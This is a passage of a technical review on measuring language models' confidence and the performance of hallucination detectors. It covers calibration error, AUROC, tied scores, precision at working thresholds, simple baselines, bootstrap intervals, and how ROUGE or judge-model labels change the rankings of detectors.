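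The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a false one. It reflects both calibration and the ability to separate correct answers from false ones (*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, 2026). The four answers have a Brier score of 0.44, worse than the 0.25 a model would get by giving every answer a confidence of 0.5. Rescaling every confidence above 0.96 to 1 and every confidence below it to 0 would reduce both the Brier score and the calibration error to 0, while the AUROC would stay at 1.0.

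Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking either. A model that is right half the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 has a calibration error of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, the best-calibrated detector had a calibration error of 0.083, after a correction to its scores, but an AUROC of only 0.527. Another detector had a higher calibration error, 0.372, but also a higher AUROC, 0.638.

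Many detectors don't produce probabilities, so they have no calibration error until someone converts their scores. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) converts each uncertainty score to a number between 0 and 1 before computing calibration error. For semantic entropy with ten samples, one could divide by the maximum of 2.30, which would turn an entropy of 0.80 into a 35% chance of error. But dividing by the maximum gives no reason to expect that 35% of such answers are false. Calibration error therefore depends on the conversion as well as the detector, whereas AUROC is the same for any conversion that preserves the order of the scores.

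### Calibration on relational facts

*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) measured calibration on relational facts, which link a subject to an object, such as a person to a place of death. Its main dataset, BEAR, has 7,731 facts in 60 relations. For each fact, a program completes a sentence with each of several options, for example "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". The sentence to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as its answer, so the model doesn't write one itself.

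The simplest confidence figure is the chosen option's share of the probability over all the options. The margin is that share minus the runner-up's. Two other versions use five phrasings of each fact. When the phrasings lead to different answers, one version takes the most common answer and the other takes the answer with the lowest confidence. Both then average the confidence over all five phrasings, counting as zero any that led to a different answer from the one taken.

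Kissling and colleagues measured calibration error with 20 bins that each hold the same number of answers. These are their results for four of the models, with accuracy averaged over the phrasings:

| Model | Accuracy | One phrasing | Margin | Five phrasings, most common answer | Five phrasings, least confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-7b | 62.4% | 0.077 | 0.046 | 0.081 | 0.042 |
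| opt-6.7b | 42.8% | 0.154 | 0.069 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| gpt2-xl | 25.3% | 0.240 | 0.128 | 0.086 | 0.068 |
| bert-base-cased | 18.1% | 0.454 | 0.295 | 0.298 | 0.218 |

BERT is a masked model, trained to fill in blanks, and the other three predict the next token. The revised study covers 21 next-token models and eight masked ones. With one phrasing, the models were consistently overconfident, and the masked ones were the most overconfident. Kissling and colleagues conclude that using several phrasings gives the best-calibrated confidence.

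The last column shows why a low calibration error isn't enough to recommend a method. Suppose four phrasings give "Afghanistan", the right answer, with a confidence of 0.8, and the fifth gives "Iran" with 0.4. Taking the most common answer gives "Afghanistan" with a confidence of 0.64. Taking the least confident answer gives "Iran" with a confidence of 0.4/5 = 0.08. This confidence is well calibrated because the answer is wrong, and its squared error is 0.006, compared with 0.13 for the right answer. Taking the least confident answer can thus improve both calibration and the Brier score by discarding correct answers. The column for the most common answer is a better guide, but it is also biased, because Kissling and colleagues count a vote without enough agreement as having no calibration error. On that measure, five phrasings didn't help gemma-7b.

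The margin also improves calibration partly because it can't be higher than the ordinary confidence, so it lowers the confidence of any overconfident model. For gemma-7b, it cut the calibration error from 0.077 to 0.046 but left the Brier score almost unchanged (0.133 and 0.134), so it probably didn't improve the ranking.

The number of options affects the results too. On a second dataset, FACTOR, which has four options per question, the average calibration error of the next-token models with one phrasing was 0.475, compared with 0.213 on BEAR. Kissling and colleagues then cut part of BEAR to five options per question. On this version, gpt2-large had an accuracy of 49.0% and a calibration error of 0.33, close to the 49.3% and 0.32 of opt-6.7b on FACTOR. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from the datasets' format, and Kissling and colleagues warn that their values are unlikely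 to transfer to questions without a list of options.

They also found that more accurate models tend to be better calibrated, and they worry that the improvement comes from the accuracy alone. This is possible, because if a model's average confidence stays at 90%, raising its accuracy from 30% to 60% halves the gap between confidence and accuracy, even if the model is no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

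### How the mix of errors changes the ranking of detectors

AUROC is unaffected by general inflation, but it does depend on which errors are in the test. It averages over all pairs of a false and a correct answer, and each pair contains either a confident error or some other error. If $w$ is the share of errors that are confident, and the detector meets the same correct answers in both kinds of pair, then

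$$\text{AUROC} = w \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{confident}} + (1 - w) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{other}}.$$

The self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues separated out can illustrate the effect. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.461 on these errors and 0.882 on the others, while P(True) had 0.625 and 0.763. Different mixtures give these overall scores:

| Share of errors that are self-consistent | Semantic entropy | P(True) |
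|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.67 |

Semantic entropy is well ahead at 10% and slightly behind at 50%. The lines cross near 42%:

$$w = \frac{0.882 - 0.763}{(0.882 - 0.763) + (0.625 - 0.461)} \approx 0.42.$$

Both detectors, and the scores they give any single answer, stay the same across the rows. Two research groups could therefore test the same detectors on the same model and disagree about which is better, just because one used questions that produce more confident errors.

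The crossing point varies a lot between models. Applying the same formula to the other results from Tan and colleagues gives these shares, above which P(True) would lead:

| Model | SciQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | never | 18% |
| Mistral-12B | 16% | 15% |

For Qwen2.5-14B on SciQ, semantic entropy scored higher on both kinds of error, so no mixture of the two could reverse the ranking. The ranking can reverse only when each detector is better at one kind of error.

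These figures are only an illustration. Tan and colleagues paired each subset of errors with the same number of correct answers, but they don't say whether they used the same correct answers each time, as the formula requires. Their table has no error margins, so the crossing points could be quite inaccurate. The formula doesn't apply to their trained probes, because they trained a separate probe for each subset, so no single detector produced both scores.

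A paper can avoid the problem by reporting the share of each kind of error and its AUROC, computed against one shared set of correct answers. Readers could then work out the AUROC for their own mix of errors. This matters for anyone who tests detectors on a small model and uses them on a large one, because the share of errors that are self-consistent rises with size in the models that Tan and colleagues tested.

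### Tied scores

A model that states 95% confidence after every answer has an AUROC of 0.5, because every pair of a true and a false answer is tied. The formula printed in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* counts only pairs in which the false answer scores strictly higher, so it would give the same model 0, the value for a perfectly reversed detector, even though the model's scores contain no information. Standard software counts each tie as half, so the printed formula may just be a simplification, but anyone who implements it as written would penalize detectors with many ties.

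Real models come close to this case. According to *Rescaling confidence* (2026), GPT-5.2 stated a confidence of 95 in 42.1% of its answers and used only 21 of the 101 values from 0 to 100. Qwen3-235B stated 95 in 51.2% of its answers and used 19 values. Their AUROCs were still 0.88 and 0.82, so a few values can be enough to separate correct answers from false ones if the model uses the lower values mostly when it is wrong.

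The signal is much weaker in small models. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 87–97% of the stated confidence scores were at the top of the scale, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, half of them false, and states less than maximum confidence for only ten, all of which are false. Those ten rank below every correct answer, and the other 40 false answers tie with the correct ones, so the AUROC is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. It exceeds 0.5 only because of those ten answers, so a different set of questions could easily change it.

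A signal that beats chance may still not be useful. In *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), a cut-off of 95 separated Gemma 3 12B's errors from its correct answers better than chance, but the AUROC of the model's stated confidence was only 0.505 on one question set.

Semantic entropy also produces ties when it counts samples instead of using their probabilities. Five samples allow only seven combinations of group sizes, from all five agreeing to all five differing, so the score has seven possible values. Answers whose samples all agree tie at zero. If 60% of answers are in that group, a cut-off can flag at most 40% of the answers without flagging all of them. A user who wants to check half of the answers has to pick the last 10% at random from the tied group.

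Tied confidence scores can distort some metrics far more than AUROC. One is the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, which plots accuracy on the answers kept against the share rejected. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and always states 95% confidence. The user can only keep every answer, with an accuracy of 0.6, or reject every answer, where accuracy is 1 by convention. A straight line between these points gives an area of 0.8, as if rejecting half of the answers would raise accuracy to 80%. A stepwise curve stays at 0.6 until the end and gives an area of 0.6, the right value for a score that carries no information about which answers are right.

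Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that this choice moved consistency sampling from first to last among five methods tested with Qwen3-32B on four text-classification datasets. Consistency sampling, which uses the share of four samples that agree, scored 0.808 with straight lines and 0.683 with steps. The probability of the answer token, which has few ties, scored 0.723 either way. The stepwise result is more believable, because random confidence scored 0.652 and the AUROC of consistency sampling was only 0.573.

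Ties also limit the choice of cut-offs. On SST-2, a dataset of positive and negative sentences, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values. Rejecting 23.6% of its answers left an accuracy of 97.9%, but reaching 98% required the next cut-off, which rejected 39.7%. Merdjanovska and colleagues replaced the stated number with a probability-weighted average of the digits the model could have written. That gave at least 630 distinct values on each dataset and reduced the rejection needed for 98% accuracy to 28.1%. Across all four datasets, the AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so the method mainly added possible cut-offs. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) combined several signals from models whose probabilities are unavailable. This gave more usable levels than stated confidence in 22 of 25 combinations of model and dataset, but similarly didn't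 generally improve the ranking.

### Performance at a working threshold

Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the one cut-off a user has to pick. Suppose half of all false answers are confident errors. Detector A ranks the other false answers above all correct answers but places the confident errors randomly among the correct answers. Detector B ranks every false answer above half of the correct answers but can't distinguish false answers from the other half. Both have an AUROC of 0.75.

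| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| False answers caught with 5% false alarms | 52.5% | 10% |
| False alarms needed to catch 95% of false answers | 90% | 47.5% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the detector wrongly flags. If false alarms are a serious problem, for example because a person has to check each one, A is clearly better. If missed errors are the bigger problem, B is better, since A can catch the confident errors only by flagging nearly every answer. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) argues for testing hallucination detectors at the cut-off people will use, especially at low false-alarm rates, because average scores can hide poor performance there. A comparison should fix the false-alarm rate in advance and report how many errors each detector catches at that rate.

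The false-alarm rate doesn't show how often a warning is right. This is the detector's precision, which also depends on the share of answers that are false. With $\pi$ as that share, $d$ as the detection rate and $f$ as the false-alarm rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi) f}.$$

A detector that catches 80% of false answers and wrongly flags 20% of correct ones has a precision of 80% when half of the answers are false. When only a tenth are false, its precision is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18) = 31%, so more than two thirds of its warnings are wrong. Many test sets, like those of Tan and colleagues, contain equal numbers of false and correct answers, so precision measured on them will be higher than the detector's precision on a model that is usually right.

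*HALLMARK* (2026) shows how far the precision of detectors of invented citations can fall when such citations are rare. If 2% of citations are invented, only 4.0% of those flagged by GPT-5.1 would really be invented. By the formula above, GPT-5.1 is only about twice as likely to flag an invented citation as a real one. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its precision would be about 67%. Precision also depends on the ratio of $d$ to $f$, so the tool with the lowest false-alarm rate wasn't the most precise, because it caught few invented citations.

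*The Illusion of Progress* reports the area under the precision–recall curve alongside AUROC. This measure summarizes precision over all cut-offs. A random detector scores 0.5 when half of the answers are false and 0.1 when a tenth are. A detector may therefore score higher on one model than on another only because the first model makes more errors.

Accuracy on the answers kept is often closer to what a user wants to know. If 50 of 100 answers are false, the earlier detector with 80% detection and 20% false alarms flags 40 of the false answers and ten correct ones. The 50 answers kept are 80% correct, up from 50%. If only ten of the 100 are false, it flags eight of them, and the user also loses 18 correct answers. The 74 answers kept are 97% correct, up from 90%. Because this measure depends heavily on the model's original accuracy, it can be used to compare detectors only on the same answers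 and at the same rejection rate.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports AUROC, the benefit of rejecting uncertain answers, and whether answer quality falls steadily as uncertainty rises. Reporting all three is more informative than reporting one, because a detector can do well on one measure and poorly on another.

### Equal inputs and separate groups

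These scores are comparable only if every detector is tested on the same answers from the same model, with one label source and one rule for refusals. The detectors should also use similar amounts of computation. Semantic entropy with ten samples uses far more than P(True) with none, so a fairer test might give P(True) the same ten samples in its prompt. If that isn't practical, the computation used should be reported next to the score. Merdjanovska and colleagues report both. In their table, averaging the stated confidence over several samples took 6.8 times as much computation as asking only for the answer. Their digit-weighting method took 1.7 times as much and had nearly the same area under the accuracy–rejection curve (0.736 compared with 0.734).

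Trained and untrained detectors should be compared in separate groups, because a trained detector can learn whatever predicts the labels. In a test on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy and 0.87 for a linear probe. A version of the probe that also trained small additions to the model's layers reached 0.90. The differences are large, but the probes were trained on thousands of labeled entities.

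Those marks came from Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, which also supplied the labels for the long-answer tests. A human annotator agreed with it on 84% of 50 entities. When Obeso and colleagues ran it on Wikipedia passages with planted errors, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. They also counted an entity as hallucinated when the search found too little information to decide, so a probe could score higher by learning to flag obscure entities, even correct ones. Semantic entropy isn't trained on labels, so it couldn't learn this rule. The probe may still be the better detector, but the gap of 0.16 reflects the benefit of labeled data as well as the quality of the method.

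The results table in *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (2026) marks every detector that needed fully labeled training data, which is an easy way to distinguish them from the others. For trained detectors, researchers should also report results on the training dataset separately from results on a new one, as Tan and colleagues do.

### Simple baselines

A new detector should also beat methods that obviously don't measure what a model knows, such as answer length. If a word-overlap rule supplies the labels, long answers tend to be labeled false, so length alone may predict the labels well. A good result for a detector that happens to favor short answers would then be weak evidence that it measures what the model knows.

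The popularity of the subject is another useful baseline. In the tests by Cheang and colleagues, page views nearly matched the probes on unassociated errors but did no better than chance on associated ones. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) compares three such signals and finds that accuracy is most strongly related to how often the subject and the right answer appear together. A detector doesn't have the right answer, but it could count how often the subject appears with the answer the model gave. That baseline would rate "Chicago" as a safe answer for Obama, so it is most informative when the results show confident errors separately.

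The third baseline uses only the text of the question, not LLaMA-3-8B's activations or answers. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo converted each question to a vector with sBERT, a language model with only 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier to predict whether LLaMA would answer correctly. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the ParaRel dataset and 0.67 to 0.70 on five others.

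Part of the reason is that a model may be good at one subject and bad at another, so a classifier can do well by recognizing the subject. Incomplete reference answers can also help the classifier. For example, Daniel Bernoulli worked in several fields, but the dataset lists only physics. A model that gives another correct field is marked wrong, and a classifier can learn which types of question lead to these grading errors.

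The researchers then divided ParaRel so that the training and test questions came from different domains:

| Method | Mixed domains | Separate domains |
|---|---|---|
| Question text only | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Probe on LLaMA's activations | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Token confidence, with one-word answers | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The probe scores far higher than token confidence when domains are mixed, but only 0.06 above the question-only baseline. Token confidence overtakes the probe when domains are separate, so the mixed-domain ranking would mislead anyone who planned to use the detector on new subjects.

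Seo and colleagues subtract the baseline's score from the probe's to estimate how much of the probe's score comes from the model's awareness of its own knowledge. The estimate is rough because it assumes that this awareness doesn't overlap with the information the baseline uses.

### Intervals on the difference

Even in a careful comparison, one detector can score higher by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, notes that question-answering evaluations usually lack error bars. The most useful confidence interval is on the difference between two detectors' scores, because both are tested on the same answers, many of which are hard for both.

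The paired bootstrap takes advantage of this. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) describes the procedure for comparing language models, and it works the same way for detectors:

1. Draw a new set of questions at random from the test set, with replacement, until it is as large as the original. Some questions will appear twice and others not at all.
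2. Compute the AUROC of both detectors on this same set, and take the difference.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Pairing can change the conclusion. Suppose two detectors score 0.80 and 0.77, each with a standard error of 0.015. If their errors were independent, the interval on the difference would run from about −0.01 to 0.07, and it would be unclear which detector is better. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.9 across the resampled sets, the interval shrinks to about 0.02 to 0.04, and the first detector is clearly better on this kind of question.

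The bootstrap should resample whole questions. If a test contains ten answers to each of 100 questions, treating them as 1,000 independent answers would make the interval too narrow, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. For a trained detector, researchers should also repeat the training, since the bootstrap only accounts for variation in the choice of test questions.

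These intervals matter most for confident errors because such errors are rare. With 60 confident errors and 60 correct answers, an AUROC of 0.65 has an interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.75, wide enough to obscure most differences reported so far between detectors. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, now runs paired bootstrap and permutation tests on a table with one row per test item.

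## How results change with the protocol

A fair comparison gives every detector the same answers and labels, but the resulting ranking may hold only for those labels. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues labeled the same answers in two ways to see how much the detectors' scores would change. In the worst case, a detector that scored well with one set of labels was only slightly better than guessing with the other.

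### One set of answers, two sets of labels

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered 3,610 questions from NQ-Open (a version of Natural Questions), 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. SQuAD's questions normally come with a passage, but here the models received only the question. For each question, each model gave one answer at a temperature of 0.1, and the researchers graded that answer. Each model also gave ten samples at a temperature of 1 for the detectors that need them.

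The first set of labels came from ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3. For the second, GPT-4o-mini classed each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and refusals counted as hallucinations.

Three of the six detectors are familiar: perplexity, semantic entropy and EigenScore. Length-normalized entropy measures how improbable the samples are, corrected for length, without grouping them by meaning. LogDet is the LLM-Check calculation on a single answer, and eRank is the effective rank of the model's activations. These are the AUROCs averaged over the three datasets, for prompts without solved examples:

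| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

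When the labels came from the judge instead of ROUGE, all six averages fell on Mistral, while on Llama three fell and three rose. EigenScore scored higher than semantic entropy on both models with ROUGE labels, but lower on both with judge labels.

Perplexity's score on Mistral's NQ-Open answers fell the most, from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues report this as a 45.9% fall, but they divide the difference by the lower score; dividing by the starting score gives 31%. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, so neither percentage is very informative. Perplexity's lead over guessing shrank by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

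Mistral answered 7.8% of the NQ-Open questions correctly according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to the judge's labels. The figures differ so much mainly because Mistral often answered in whole sentences, which ROUGE marks false when the reference is a word or two.

Adding five solved examples with very short answers to the prompt raised Mistral's ROUGE accuracy on NQ-Open from 7.8% to 20.9%, while its accuracy according to the judge fell slightly, from 39.0% to 35.8%. The examples evidently changed how Mistral worded its answers more than what it got right. On Llama, they also brought the AUROCs computed with ROUGE labels and judge labels closer together, and perplexity's AUROC averaged 0.78 with either. On Mistral, perplexity's AUROC still fell from 0.78 to 0.64 when the label source changed.

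### How reliable these figures are

To decide which labels to trust, Janiak and colleagues had three people mark 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. They balanced the sample to include answers to which ROUGE and the judge gave different labels. The precision, recall and agreement they report fit a sample in which people marked 70 answers false and 130 correct. On those counts, ROUGE and the judge each flagged 67 of the 70 false answers, but the judge also flagged 24 correct answers and ROUGE flagged 100.

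Because of this selection, the error rates don't apply directly to ordinary answers, but the full results also count against ROUGE. For Mistral on NQ-Open, ROUGE gives a much lower accuracy than the judge does. Given the size of the gap, ROUGE must have rejected at least 80% of the answers the judge accepted when no solved examples were provided, and at least 42% when they were. In 2026, Valjakka and colleagues compared ROUGE with human marks on other answers and also found poor agreement.

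The judge wrongly flagged 18% of the correct answers in the human-marked sample. It also counts refusals as hallucinations. Llama refused 692 NQ-Open questions when the prompt contained solved examples, and these refusals make up 27% of its hallucination labels. The AUROC therefore partly measures whether a detector ranks refusals as risky.

Most results come from a single run. With a few thousand questions per dataset, an AUROC of 0.70 has an uncertainty of about ±0.02 from the choice of questions alone. This noise is far too small to explain the fall from 0.852 to 0.584, but it could explain many of the smaller differences.

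Some figures in *The Illusion of Progress* also conflict. For perplexity on Mistral's SQuAD answers, the main table gives 0.516 with ROUGE labels, but a later table that seems to start from the same measurements gives 0.842. The published version still has 0.516 in its main table. That figure is suspicious because perplexity scored 0.852 and 0.843 on the other two datasets, but a reader can't tell whether 0.516 or 0.842 is right.

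The direction of the scores may be a bigger problem. The researchers may have decided whether a high or a low score meant risk separately for each combination of model, dataset and label source, taking whichever worked better. None of the 216 AUROCs for individual datasets in the two full results tables is below 0.5, although 12 are between 0.50 and 0.52. If the researchers had fixed the direction in advance, some of the weak detectors should have scored just below 0.5.

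This could change what the largest fall means. Perplexity on Mistral had a correlation of −0.42 with answer length, so longer answers tended to have lower perplexity, and ROUGE marked most long answers false. The score of 0.852 may therefore come from treating low perplexity as a sign that an answer is false, the opposite of its usual use. If so, using perplexity in the usual direction would have given a score of 0.148.

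The areas under the precision–recall curve have a related fault. For perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, the reported area with ROUGE labels is 0.664. But 92.2% of these answers are false under ROUGE, and at that rate even the worst possible ranking would give an area of about 0.78. At least some of the reported areas must therefore use a different definition from the one in the text, so they aren't a sound basis for comparing detectors.

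### Answer length as a detector

Janiak and colleagues also tested three detectors that only count tokens: the length of the marked answer, the average length of the ten samples, and the standard deviation of those ten lengths. With ROUGE labels and no solved examples, answer length had an average AUROC of 0.790 on Llama and 0.908 on Mistral, higher than any of the other six detectors. That result is mostly due to ROUGE's bias against long answers.

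The more interesting test uses the judge's labels. These are the averages with solved examples in the prompt:

| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore | 0.746 | 0.694 |
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of the samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of the lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

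Length is a strong baseline here. On Mistral, the length of a single answer did as well as EigenScore, which needs ten samples and access to the activations. But the paper's claim that length can match or exceed semantic entropy is true only in a weak sense. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, the best length measure tied with semantic entropy once (0.730 on Llama's NQ-Open answers) and beat it once, by 0.007. The best length measure on Llama was also the worst on Mistral, so a user would have to know which one to use for a given model.

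Length may predict errors for several reasons. Janiak and colleagues suggest that a model adds context to keep a false answer coherent, and that one mistake leads to others. Refusals probably also contribute on Llama, because "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than an answer like "Paris". Refusals can't explain much of the result on Mistral, which refused only 117 NQ-Open questions with the same prompt.

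EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, and eRank's was 0.76 and 0.80. The paper concludes that such detectors may mainly measure length. However, a model might write more when it is unsure, and a good measure of uncertainty would then also rise with length. Perplexity had a correlation of 0.84 with length on Llama, but its average AUROC didn't fall when the labels changed. A better test would compare false and correct answers of equal length. Length alone would then have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, so any detector that scored higher would have to be using other information.

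### The repetition test

To isolate the effect of length, Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers. This adds no facts and removes none, so it shouldn't make errors easier to find. With ROUGE labels, the AUROC rose anyway:

| Dataset | Original | 1 repetition | 2 repetitions | 4 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
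| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

The table doesn't name the detector, but the starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match those for perplexity. The conflicting 0.842 comes from the SQuAD row.

A short calculation suggests why the score rises. If the reference and the answer are both "1813", five copies of the answer still score 0.33 on ROUGE-L and pass the 0.3 cut-off. The answer "In 1813" scores 0.67 at first, but five copies score 0.18 and fail. As the repetitions increase, only the very shortest answers keep the label "correct". The labels then depend even more on length, so any detector whose scores vary with length appears to improve.

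This result shows that a ROUGE-based AUROC can rise without any improvement in detection. It doesn't measure how much ordinary evaluations are inflated, because models seldom repeat a whole answer five times.

### When label errors lower a score and when they raise it

One might expect bad labels to make every detector look worse. Santilli and colleagues prove that this is true only if the errors are unrelated to the detector. Let $a$ be the share of answers labeled correct that really are correct, and $b$ the share of answers labeled false that really are false. Their formula then simplifies to

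$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (a + b - 1)\,(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5).$$

Suppose 10% of each labeled class is wrong, so that $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 then has a measured AUROC of $0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.74$, and one with a true AUROC of 0.77 has a measured AUROC of 0.716. The ranking is unchanged, but the gap shrinks from 0.030 to 0.024, so it takes more questions to establish which detector is better.

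Label errors are "unrelated" to detector scores if, among the truly correct answers, the mislabeled ones have the same distribution of scores as the others, and the same holds among the false answers. If this is true and $a + b$ is above 1, label errors can only move an AUROC toward 0.5.

Mistral's perplexity scores on NQ-Open break the condition that ROUGE's errors be unrelated to the score being tested. If the judge's labels are correct, perplexity's true AUROC is 0.584. The accuracy figures imply that at least 34% of the answers ROUGE marked false were correct, so $b$, the share that were actually false, is at most 0.66. Even if every answer ROUGE accepted was correct, unrelated errors would give an AUROC of at most 0.556. The reported AUROC was 0.852, so ROUGE's errors must have been strongly related to perplexity.

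For example, suppose a test set has four answers: a short correct one, a long correct one, a short false one and a long false one. A detector that flags long answers has a true AUROC of 0.5, because length is unrelated to correctness in this set. If the label source marks both long answers false and both short ones correct, the detector's measured AUROC is 1.0. A detector that flags short answers also has a true AUROC of 0.5, but its measured AUROC is 0.

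Factors other than length can also affect both the scores and the labels. Santilli and colleagues point out that rare words can raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce an answer's overlap with the reference. They also suspect that a judge model's labels and a model's stated confidence could both depend on writing style. A trained detector can also learn the mistakes in its training labels, and it will then look best when the test labels contain the same mistakes.

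### A second test of the length effect

Santilli and colleagues scored eight detectors and two length baselines on four models with about 7 billion parameters (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral) and four datasets, changing only the label source. The ranking changed, as it did in *The Illusion of Progress*. The length baselines did well with labels from word overlap or text similarity, but came last with labels from judge models.

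Each of 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B received four human marks. The judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, had a kappa of 0.80 to 0.85 with the individual annotators, close to the 0.83 to 0.86 between annotators. ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.5 had a kappa of 0. The prompt had asked for a complete sentence, so this rule marked nearly every answer false.

Lowering the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.1 didn't solve the problem, because it greatly improved results on TriviaQA but made them much worse on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Kappa rose from 0.07–0.09 to 0.41–0.47 on TriviaQA and fell from 0.38–0.48 to 0.10–0.13 on SimpleQA.

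A version of ROUGE-L that ignores answer length did better, with a kappa of 0.71 to 0.75. It checks only how much of the reference appears in the answer. But "Melbourne or Sydney or Perth" would get the same score as "Melbourne", so a model could pass by listing guesses.

The human annotators had to ignore their own knowledge and decide whether an answer meant the same as the reference. They could reject an added detail that contradicted the reference but could not catch other false details, so the judge's good agreement with them applies to the main answer, not to everything in the sentence.

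The two papers report different results for answer length as a detector when a judge grades the answers. Length remained competitive in *The Illusion of Progress*, but Santilli and colleagues found it the worst detector. The prompts may explain the difference. Asking for one brief but complete sentence makes answers similar in length. Asking for an answer "as briefly as possible" produces single words when the model follows the instruction and whole sentences when it doesn't, and the model may follow it more often when it knows the answer. The datasets also differed, since Santilli and colleagues supplied the passage for SQuAD. Nobody has tested these explanations by changing one factor at a time in these two setups.

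### New models, wordings, languages and datasets

A result on one model may not hold on another, even if everything else stays the same. With judge labels and solved examples in the prompt, perplexity had the highest average AUROC of the six detectors on Llama and the lowest on Mistral. The two models are similar in size and answered the same questions, so comparing the detectors on only one of them would have been misleading.

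Results also depend on how the question is worded. In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) compared five kinds of detector on eight open models from the Falcon and Mistral families. They used one of the eight, the instruction-tuned Mixtral, to write ten paraphrases of each question or statement. After they removed repeats and changes of meaning, about eight paraphrases per original remained on average. They also translated the originals into French and Polish. The models' confidence often changed across versions with the same meaning, so a detector that correctly flags one wording of the question about Johnston's birthplace may fail to flag another.

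This makes it harder to interpret their main finding, that trained probes gave the most reliable confidence estimates. A probe can be the best detector on the original wording and still be unstable across paraphrases, so a test should report both results. It should also keep all paraphrases of a question together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, a probe could do well by memorizing the question.

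Detectors with the same name may also use different inputs. When Mahaut and colleagues predicted whether a model could answer a question, they computed "sequence probability" as the average log-probability of the *question's* tokens, which measures how unlikely the question's text is under the model. Most other papers use the answer's tokens.

*CrossHallu* provides the most direct evidence on how results change across languages. Alansari and colleagues used 772 TruthfulQA questions in English and in Arabic translation, which kept the subject matter the same. For each model, they trained a small neural network on features of the model's internal states and token probabilities in one language, then tested it in the other. For all six models, the network performed worse than when it was trained and tested in the same language, and the size of the loss depended on the model and the direction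 of transfer. Transfer worked better for two multilingual models, Phi-4-mini and Aya, than for the models built mainly for Arabic.

Even without transfer, no model was consistently the easiest to monitor. Aya had the highest AUROC on the English questions (0.83), but Ministral had the highest on their Arabic translation (0.79). On HalluScore, the separate set of Arabic questions, Aya reached 0.80 and Phi-4-mini 0.57.

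Part of the loss in transfer could come from how the researchers scaled the features. In the single-language tests, they fitted the scaling on the training data and applied it to the test data. In the cross-language tests, they rescaled each language's features separately, because token probabilities are systematically lower in Arabic. This change is reasonable, but it means the two conditions differ in more than language. It also requires a batch of answers in the new language before the detector can score any of them, and a real system might not have one.

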